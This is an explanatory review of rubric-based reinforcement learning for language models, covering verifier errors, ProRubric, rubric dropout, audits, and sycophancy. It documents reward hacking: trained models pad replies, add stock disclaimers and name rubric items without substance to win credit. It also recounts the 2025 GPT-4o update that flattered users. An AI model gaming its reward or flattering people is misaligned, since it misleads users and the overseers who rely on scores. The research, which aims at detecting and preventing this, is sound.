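*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., Scale AI, May 2026) separates the verifier's mistakes from the rubric's gaps. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They did two runs in each field, changing only the training verifier. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

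Every 25 training steps, the team looked for criteria that the training verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a model gains credit for three criteria weighted 2, 1 and 1, and all three panel models reject the credit for the first. The exploitation rate is 2/4, or 50%.

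| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting values alone don't measure gaming, because a verifier that makes random mistakes will credit some criteria it rejected at the previous check even if the model has learned nothing. The rise is better evidence of gaming, but it could also occur because chance passes make up more of the new credit as the model runs out of real improvements.

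Results on an outside test, HealthBench, support the team's reading. HealthBench is a public set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Exploitation under the weak verifier rose about as much in larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

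### Three kinds of verifier error

The team collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and had a language model describe and sort them. The library examples here are invented:

| Error | Example | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | The notice must give the opening and closing dates but gives only one | 36.0% |
| Treating implied content as stated | The notice must say that entry is free but says only that everyone is welcome | 34.6% |
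| Matching the topic instead of the claim | The notice must give the children's opening hours but only describes the children's section | 29.4% |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The grading instructions already required both verifiers to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so splitting a compound criterion into single requirements is a safer fix than writing a stricter prompt.

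Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied it, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. In one example, a heart patient asks how often to attend check-ups, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The reply only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it. A model can learn to write such remarks instead of asking the question.

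### Better rubric scores, worse replies

A strong verifier doesn't remove the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model they had trained under the strong verifier. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

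| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The comparison without the rubric somewhat favoured the original model's style, because the judges had instructions to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. But those instructions alone would not make a correct claim look false, so the drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

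The team thinks this happens because rubrics specify what to include much more fully than what to avoid. In 500 medical rubrics, presence-based criteria, which reward a reply for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require a reply to be free of errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Simple "mentions X" items carried 3.3% of the weight, while about half was on specific assertions, such as a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy.

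Training raised the share of presence-based criteria that replies met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add one to almost any medical reply. Average reply length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Replies that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims. The share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many of these criteria a reply met.

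These are correlations. The team didn't train a model on a rubric with more penalties, which would be the direct test of its explanation.

### What a weighted sum pays for

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, the public rubric collection that Mahmoud and colleagues had also used. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

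Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long answer.

The paper bases its argument on the fact that a weighted sum trades one criterion against another at a fixed rate, regardless of how hard each is to meet. If their weights are equal, a correct decision about emergency care earns the same reward as a reminder to drink water, which almost any model can produce. The model therefore gains more reward with less effort by meeting easy criteria.

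A designer can look for this incentive before training. The authors edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100. ProRubric, in the last column, is the method they propose:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
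| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase row shows how much the reward changes when only the wording changes. Under the weighted sum, a model could delete its most important advice, name one more item, and score about six points higher.

### Conjunctive grouping and failure clauses

ProRubric sorts a checklist into two to five groups and pays for a group only if the reply meets everything in it:

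reward = Σₖ (Wₖ × product of the qᵢ in group k) / Σₖ Wₖ

Wₖ is the total weight of group k. For each criterion i in the group, qᵢ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion or, when the criterion describes a fault, avoids that fault. Otherwise, qᵢ is 0.

Grouping makes progress on one criterion worth more if the model usually meets the others in the group, and much less if it rarely does. In a group of three criteria with a weight of 1 each, raising the chance of meeting one by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected points under a weighted sum. With grouping, it adds 0.1 × 3 × the chance of meeting both of the others. If the model meets each of those independently 90% of the time, the gain is 0.24, but if it meets each only 20% of the time, the gain is 0.012.

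A language model also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description ending in a failure clause, which states when a reply earns nothing for that group, whatever else it contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognizing an emergency fails if the reply presents the situation as non-urgent. But that group carries only 59 of the 233 points, and the group scores are added together, so a reply can miss the emergency and still earn much of the total from the other groups.

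### Which changes helped

The authors changed one part of the reward at a time. These are averages over three runs:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 |
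| Weighted sum plus one criterion on relevance and scope | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric plus the criterion on relevance and scope | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. Scoring the whole ungrouped checklist at once did about as well as the full method. ProRubric scored a further 1.9 points above plain grouping, which is less than the typical variation between runs. A version that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, so the strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential either. In all these versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

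Length alone doesn't explain the collapse, since replies 42% shorter were no more appropriate. The drift penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning.

ProRubric still left the model's appropriateness score well below where it started. A model trained to imitate example replies, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, did better, reaching 66.3 with about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric. But it lost more than five points on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge, while ProRubric held steady on one and gained on the other. A designer who cares mainly about one narrow task may do better with good examples than with a cleverer reward.

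### Why medicine collapsed and writing did not

The paper also covers models trained for science, general dialogue and writing. It compares the four fields using general criteria: whether a reply answers the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unnecessary material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns give the change in the weighted sum from each of two edits to the untrained model's answers.

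| Field | Change after training, weighted sum | Change after training, ProRubric | Paid for naming an item | Paid for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In medicine, a model can raise its score by mentioning a topic without saying anything substantive about it, or by adding real but unwanted detail. In science, naming a concept doesn't raise the score, because a typical criterion requires a derivation. The model has to add real material, which makes its replies more complete and less focused.

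In writing, the trained model's replies improved even though the rubric rewarded unrequested substance almost as much as the medical rubric did. The authors don't settle the reason, but suggest that a writing model may work extra material into the text instead of tacking it on. The untrained model also scored lowest in writing, at 38.9, so it had more room to improve. Without human judgements of the texts, the result is only mildly encouraging for rubrics about taste.

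The fields differ in their rubrics as well as their tasks. Science prompts averaged 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while prompts in the other fields had about 30 positively weighted criteria. Four fields are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

### Gaps in the rubric or the weighted sum?

The grouping experiment is the best evidence against the weighted sum. The wording of the criteria stayed the same, but appropriateness rose by 8.9 points. Coverage also rose, so the gain in appropriateness didn't come from the model learning less.

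But filling a gap in the rubric helped almost as much. Keeping the weighted sum and adding one criterion, that the reply answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. That criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check, so the comparison favors it. Still, Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation would predict the gain. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric raised appropriateness by 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they mostly fix different problems.

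Other results also point to gaps in the criteria. Recommending a needless test barely lowered the score under the weighted sum because no criterion forbade it. Grouping alone increased the penalty only slightly, while ProRubric's failure clauses, which add new prohibitions, increased it much more. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric's rewritten criteria recovered 7.5. If compensation were the main problem, tripling the weight of the critical criteria should have helped at least a little, but it did not.

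Neither explanation is sufficient, so a designer should act on both. Adding a criterion is easier because it requires no regrouping. The library could first require that a notice contain only what a visitor needs, then group facts that are useful only together, such as an event's date and place.

Grouping has its own risk because it creates compound criteria, which verifiers often mark as met when an answer satisfies only part of them. ProRubric's judge reads a whole group and returns one verdict. It might be safer to grade each fact separately and have a program multiply the results, though the paper doesn't test this.

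### Auditing a training run

An audit can begin before training, with the edits described above. The library could take 100 notices, delete the date from some, add a needless paragraph to others, and paraphrase the rest. If the reward barely changes when the date is missing, or rises with the padding, the model will probably learn to exploit that during training.

A second, stronger judge can grade a sample of replies during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout*, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded only the samples. When the largest model was trained on medicine, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%.

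The designer should watch whether the two scores rise or fall, rather than the gap between them. A judge that is always too harsh gives lower scores throughout, but its harshness can't make those scores fall while the other score rises. A judge whose errors change as the replies change could produce that pattern, so the designer should also read some of the replies.

A second judge that uses the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out, so the designer also needs criteria that training never uses, preferably from different writers. The choice of judge also matters. In the ProRubric study, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge, but by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first check should come early, because when the study repeated the medical runs and tested them every 50 steps, more than half of the total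 fall had happened by the first test.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no judge. The model writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and the designer measures how probable the model finds those replies with and without the rubric:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing when it can see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training reward was not a useful warning sign under the weak verifier. But a model that had fully absorbed a bad rubric would also have a gap near zero, so the gap can't replace held-out criteria.

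Finally, the designer can have judges compare replies from before and after training without seeing a rubric. Using more than one judge is essential because their preferences can differ widely. In the ProRubric study's science comparisons, excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's reply 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 90.3% of the time. Both judged the same replies, and the trained model's were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the added completeness despite the length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. Only the people who will use the model can decide whether the completeness justifies the length. In medicine both judges preferred the untrained model, and in writing both almost always preferred the trained one.

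### Dropping criteria at random

Shan and Shao describe rubric gaming as overfitting to one fixed set of criteria. Rubric Dropout adapts a standard remedy for overfitting by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all replies to the prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward for it only in the steps that keep that criterion.

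The table gives the stronger judge's scores on separate tests. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and field | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
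| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, the model without dropout was better at its peak than any model late in training. A designer would therefore gain more by auditing the run and keeping the best saved version than by adding dropout and training to the end.

The gains in medicine are also uncertain, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1, slightly below the model without dropout, so the repeat did not reproduce the apparent three-point gain. The gains in science are larger and more consistent.

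Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If two near-duplicate criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only about 25% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six settings, though the largest gain depends on the weak repeat run.

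The same experiments raise a doubt about POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which replies differ. In medicine, its final score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for fixed weights, and the training judge gave more undeserved credit. Yang and colleagues suspect that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to game. Their version lacked POW3R's balancing between categories because the rubrics had no category labels.

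Dropout suits long rubrics in which no single item is vital. A library with four checks would gain little from it, and should never drop the check on the opening date.

### Repairing the rubric

Trying to exploit a rubric before training can also reveal its gaps. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad reply that passes every criterion, a separate judge confirms the fault, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The process runs for up to seven rounds. In a simple case, a rubric checked only that a reply named Paris as the capital of France, so a reply that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric checks the location too.

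Rubrics from this process, RubricArmor, picked the better of two replies 77.1% of the time across nine test sets. The best competing method scored 74.0%, and rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt scored 70.1%. Trying to game the rubric seems to matter, because accuracy was only 72.8% when the models wrote and examined replies without doing so. As a training reward, RubricArmor gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings. At the library, a colleague could test the rubric the same way by spending an afternoon writing terrible notices that pass every check.

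*MetaRubric* revises the rubric during training instead. Its judge scores each criterion on whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest of the three scores. Between training stages, the system clarifies criteria that the model's replies have shown to be ambiguous. It keeps a revision only if the judge then agrees better with a panel of stronger models and the criterion's meaning hasn't changed. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most often.

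MetaRubric, which revises the rubric, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 8.8 to 13.0, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 10.6. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without revising the rubric. With the two other models, MetaRubric scored less than a point higher than Dr. GRPO. Each result comes from one run.

The revised rubric produced little of the gain by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh Qwen3-4B on the final version from the start, it scored only 9.0, recovering 5% of the full method's gain. On a test of dental X-rays, it recovered 21%. They suggest that each revision suits the errors the model is making at that stage. If so, a designer can't simply take the rubric from the end of one training run and use it from the start of the next.

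## What separate scores reveal and hide about trade-offs

A designer who scores factual accuracy and warmth separately still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The designer can express that decision as a weight, but the weight doesn't show how much accuracy or warmth the model will lose. The designer finds that out by training with different weights and measuring each criterion in the results.

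### A small Pareto front

Suppose the library trains four versions of its model, each with a different split of weight between checks and warmth. A fifth version, T, comes from an older training method. Each version writes a few hundred notices. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Weight on checks | Checks passed | Warmth | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
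| Q | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

On a plot of checks against warmth, P, Q, R and S form the Pareto front, because none of the five versions beats any of them on both scores. T lies behind the front, since Q and R are each more accurate and warmer than T. A library that cares mostly about facts could reasonably choose P, but nobody has a reason to choose T. The averages don't show this difference, because T's is almost as high as P's.

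Q and R have the same average. If the library replaced Q with R, failed checks would rise from 6% to 20%, and anyone who tracked only the average would see no change.

The plot also shows how much the check score falls as warmth rises. Moving from P to Q raises warmth by 0.20 and lowers the check score by only 0.04, while moving from R to S raises warmth by only 0.06 and lowers the check score by 0.20. The weights don't contain this information, and they are an even less reliable guide in real training because the algorithm rescales the rewards. So factoring does move the trade-off into the weights, but it also lets the designer see how each setting of the weights affects both scores.

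A measured Pareto front depends on the training method as well as the problem. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that the true front is unknown in real applications, and that better data or algorithms could improve on any measured front. A developer who reports having to trade accuracy for warmth may therefore have shown only that one method required it.

Each score on the plot is also an average over many prompts. The blogger Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked the company's model, Claude, for personal guidance. The rate was 25% when the conversation was about relationships and 38% when it was about spirituality.

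### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A plot can't show a trade-off with a quality that nobody has scored. OpenAI ran into this problem on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update.

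OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

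Changes that are harmless individually can cause a problem together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.80 and a flattering one 0.60, and that three changes each shift the comparison by 0.08 towards flattery. With any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.12, so testing each change separately reveals no problem. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.04 and training starts to favour it, even though the primary signal hasn't changed. The real interaction was probably messier, since memory and fresher data aren't terms in a reward.

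OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, according to measures that included thumbs-up ratings. Flattery can raise those measures as well as the new reward, so the test had much the same bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the good aggregate results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

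By the definitions used here, OpenAI had a factored reward, but the separate signals didn't protect it. A thumbs-up is an overall verdict, and adding such a reward to others can lower any quality that people don't notice or don't want. Only a separate measure of that quality will show the drop.

A poor score must also be able to block a release. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, so it might have gone ahead with the release despite a poor sycophancy score.

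OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it gives neither the weights nor results from training without the new reward. Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed, whether a smaller weight would have been enough, or whether the primary signal was one score or a combination of several.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when user tests look good. For its next major model, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users,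 sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

These are large improvements, though the two models differ in many other ways. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the final scores, the figures probably overstate the gains somewhat. A sycophancy score also can't show whether the model has become needlessly cold or contrary, which would need a separate score.

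### When a taste score averages people who disagree

Scoring warmth separately exposes the trade-off between warmth and facts, but not the trade-offs between readers who want different kinds of warmth. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as the identity of the person choosing.

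They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model deals with hidden context by ranking replies according to a voting rule, the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to fit any scores. Leaving out comparisons of a reply with itself, which don't affect the order, the rule is:

Borda count of a reply = average share of people who prefer it to each of the other replies

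Suppose the library tries three styles of notice, all with the same facts. Of 100 readers, 60 like plain best, then warm, then jokey. The other 40 like warm best, then jokey, then plain. The table shows how many readers prefer the style in each row to the style in each column:

| Style | Over plain | Over warm | Over jokey | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Warm | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
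| Jokey | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Plain beats each of the other styles head to head, but warm has the highest Borda count. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares gives warm a reward about 0.3 higher than plain. It therefore predicts that 58% of readers prefer warm to plain, but only 40% do.

If the library had never tried jokey notices, plain would have beaten warm by 60 to 40. Including a style that is nobody's favourite therefore changes which style training reinforces. Warm may still be the better choice, because every reader ranks it first or second, but the library never chose the rule that selected it. An and Du (2026) make the general point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives work as voting rules even when designers mean to stay neutral.

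The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 readers who like plain notices claimed to prefer jokey to warm, warm would drop to 40%, jokey would rise to 50%, and plain would win with 60%.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose including this information makes an answer 1 point less useful to 80% of users and 20 points more useful to the other 20%. Average usefulness rises by 3.2 points per user, but users prefer the answer without the information in four comparisons out of five, so training removes it. The researchers also prove that no method can reliably recover average usefulness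 from comparisons alone. They warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme preferences dominate.

The criterion an annotator used can also be hidden context. The same researchers used a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on the whole, using data that didn't show which criterion an annotator had used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

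| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a second kind of reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. Here r² is the share of the variation in scores that the replies account for. A low value suggests that something unrecorded is affecting people's choices. The library could calculate r² for comparisons of warmth, and a low value would be a reason to check whether its readers fall into groups.

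Such a model also allows more cautious scoring. When the researchers judged each reply by the low end of its predicted score range, one version scored the harmful reply higher in only 13.4% of jailbreaks, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. But a developer who knows which question each annotator answered can more simply record that and train separate models. The library could keep an anonymous code for each reader and check whether one taste score describes them all.

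### Letting users choose the weights

*One Model for All* (2026) says that standard training on human feedback commits a model to a "single, developer-chosen average preference". Developers could instead let each user set the balance between criteria. Training a separate model for every possible balance would be too expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods.

Rame and colleagues train one model per reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the models' parameters. A user who wants 70% facts and 30% warmth would get

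blended model = 0.7 × parameters of the facts model + 0.3 × parameters of the warmth model

Blending the models works because brief training leaves them close to their shared starting point. In tests on summaries, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy, the blends produced nearly the same trade-off front as models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards. The area between each front and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for blends and 0.340 for weighted sums on news articles, and 1.176 for blends and 1.186 for weighted sums on Reddit posts. Blending needed only two training runs, however many balances between the rewards users might want.

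Other methods train a single model to follow weights given in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, begin each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and reward the reply by those weights. They found that training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness the model then covered few of the possible trade-offs. Their system, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently does worst. It produced the best set of trade-offs on most of the tasks they tried, using about nine GPU-hours, a tenth of the computing needed to train a separate model for each balance.

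Weights in a prompt may still give imprecise control. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the results can depend on how the prompt expresses the weights, and describes methods that build the weights into the model's parameters instead. Even with precise control, few people could say whether they want 20% or 30% warmth.

Examples may be easier to give than percentages. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, built a reward model from 20 specialized parts and adjusted only the mix of parts to suit a new preference, such as humour or scientific rigour. With 50 example choices, the model's accuracy on these preferences rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%. Without the training that kept the parts distinct, the same design gained 9.6 points. On a test that imitates individual users, though, the improvement was only 2.5 points. A person's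 tastes are probably harder to capture than a single named quality.

### A fixed floor, with taste left to the user

Each of these methods could let a user set an essential quality too low. A visitor might reasonably want a warmer notice, but not one that is only 70% accurate. In MAESTRO's example, a user could set harmlessness to zero. Wang and colleagues warn that personalization could bypass safety constraints and reinforce addictive use.

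A third option keeps the checks fixed and lets users adjust only taste. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar division in its rules for model behaviour, between a small set of hard rules that apply whatever the user asks and a larger set of defaults that can be overridden. For example, a user can ask for insulting jokes about themselves, but not for help making a bomb. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the latest version keeps this division. A designer could train the same division by gating the reward on the checks and applying the user's weights only to the taste scores, although OpenAI's document sets out rules of conduct, not a reward formula.

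It is hard to decide what belongs in the floor. Sycophancy looks like a matter of taste when a user wants encouragement, but like a failure of honesty when the model praises a bad plan. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised users more control and a choice of personalities, because one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. More control helps people who dislike flattery, but it could bring the problem back for those who enjoy it unless the floor includes candour.

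### Should developers set the weights?

Developers have good reasons to keep control of some weights. They can test one balance far more thoroughly than a continuous range. Some criteria protect people other than the user, so the user shouldn't be able to trade those criteria away. Users' immediate reactions can also be a poor guide to what serves them, as the thumbs ratings suggest. Most people will probably never change a setting, so even an adjustable system needs someone to choose a sensible default.

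One argument against letting developers settle trade-offs is that they may have no special authority over them. Rame and colleagues argue that fixing trade-offs before training shifts responsibility to engineers, makes the system less transparent, and can represent marginalized groups unfairly. This objection is strongest for taste, where the developer's preference is just one more opinion, and weak for checkable criteria such as whether a date is correct.

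The fixed floor therefore seems the best of the three options for most public services. The developer would be responsible for the floor and the default, and users could change the rest. One weighting for everyone still makes sense for the library's printed notices, since all visitors read the same copy.

### What to publish

People can't judge the choice of weights unless the developer discloses it, no matter who sets them. The published weights mean little without the scale of each score and the way training rescales it. If the weights change during training, as in the methods in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), the developer should also publish the rule for changing them. Results for at least one other set of weights would show how far the chosen balance lowered some scores to raise others. The Fine-Grained RLHF team, for example,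 reported all three scores at three settings of one weight.

The developer should also publish each criterion's score before and after an update, broken down by topic where the risk differs between topics. These should include criteria that carry no weight in the reward, since training is most likely to damage those without anyone noticing. The developer should name the criteria that can block a release and set their limits before seeing the results, because otherwise good averages can make it easy to dismiss an inconvenient score.

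If the library were considering a move from version Q to version R, its disclosure might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight, Q | Weight, R | Score, Q | Score, R | Blocks release if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.80 | Below 0.90 |
| Warmth | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.74 | Never |
| Wrongly implies that visitors must book | None | None | 2% | 6% | Above 3% |

R has the same average as Q on the two rewarded criteria but fails both limits the library set in advance.

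## When one overall score works better

Separate scores are useful only if the criteria together cover what makes a reply good. For some writing they can't, because the quality depends on how the parts fit together. Separate scores can also duplicate one another, and each one takes time and money to produce. A single overall score may then cost less and better reflect what readers want.

### Parts that have to fit together

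Suppose the library is announcing a story hour, and the model can choose between two openings and two endings:

| | "Bring your loudest roar." | "Bring an eyepatch." |
|---|---|---|
| "Calling all dragons!" | Works | Puzzling |
| "Calling all pirates!" | Puzzling | Works |

The two openings and two endings are all lively, but only two of the four possible notices make sense. A grader that scores openings and endings separately can't rank both of those above the other two. If the dragon opening scores at least as high as the pirate one, putting it in the pirate notice won't lower the reward, even though the notice no longer makes sense. If the pirate opening scores higher, putting it in the dragon notice won't lower the reward either. This holds for any rule under which a better score on one part never lowers the reward, including weighted sums, gates and taking the lowest score.

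The designer could add a criterion such as "the ending follows from the opening", but a grader has to read the whole notice to check that. A longer text would need many such criteria, since ten paragraphs form 45 pairs. Someone who judges the notice as a whole will see the mismatch even if nobody thought to list it. Sadler gave much the same reason for judging essays as wholes.

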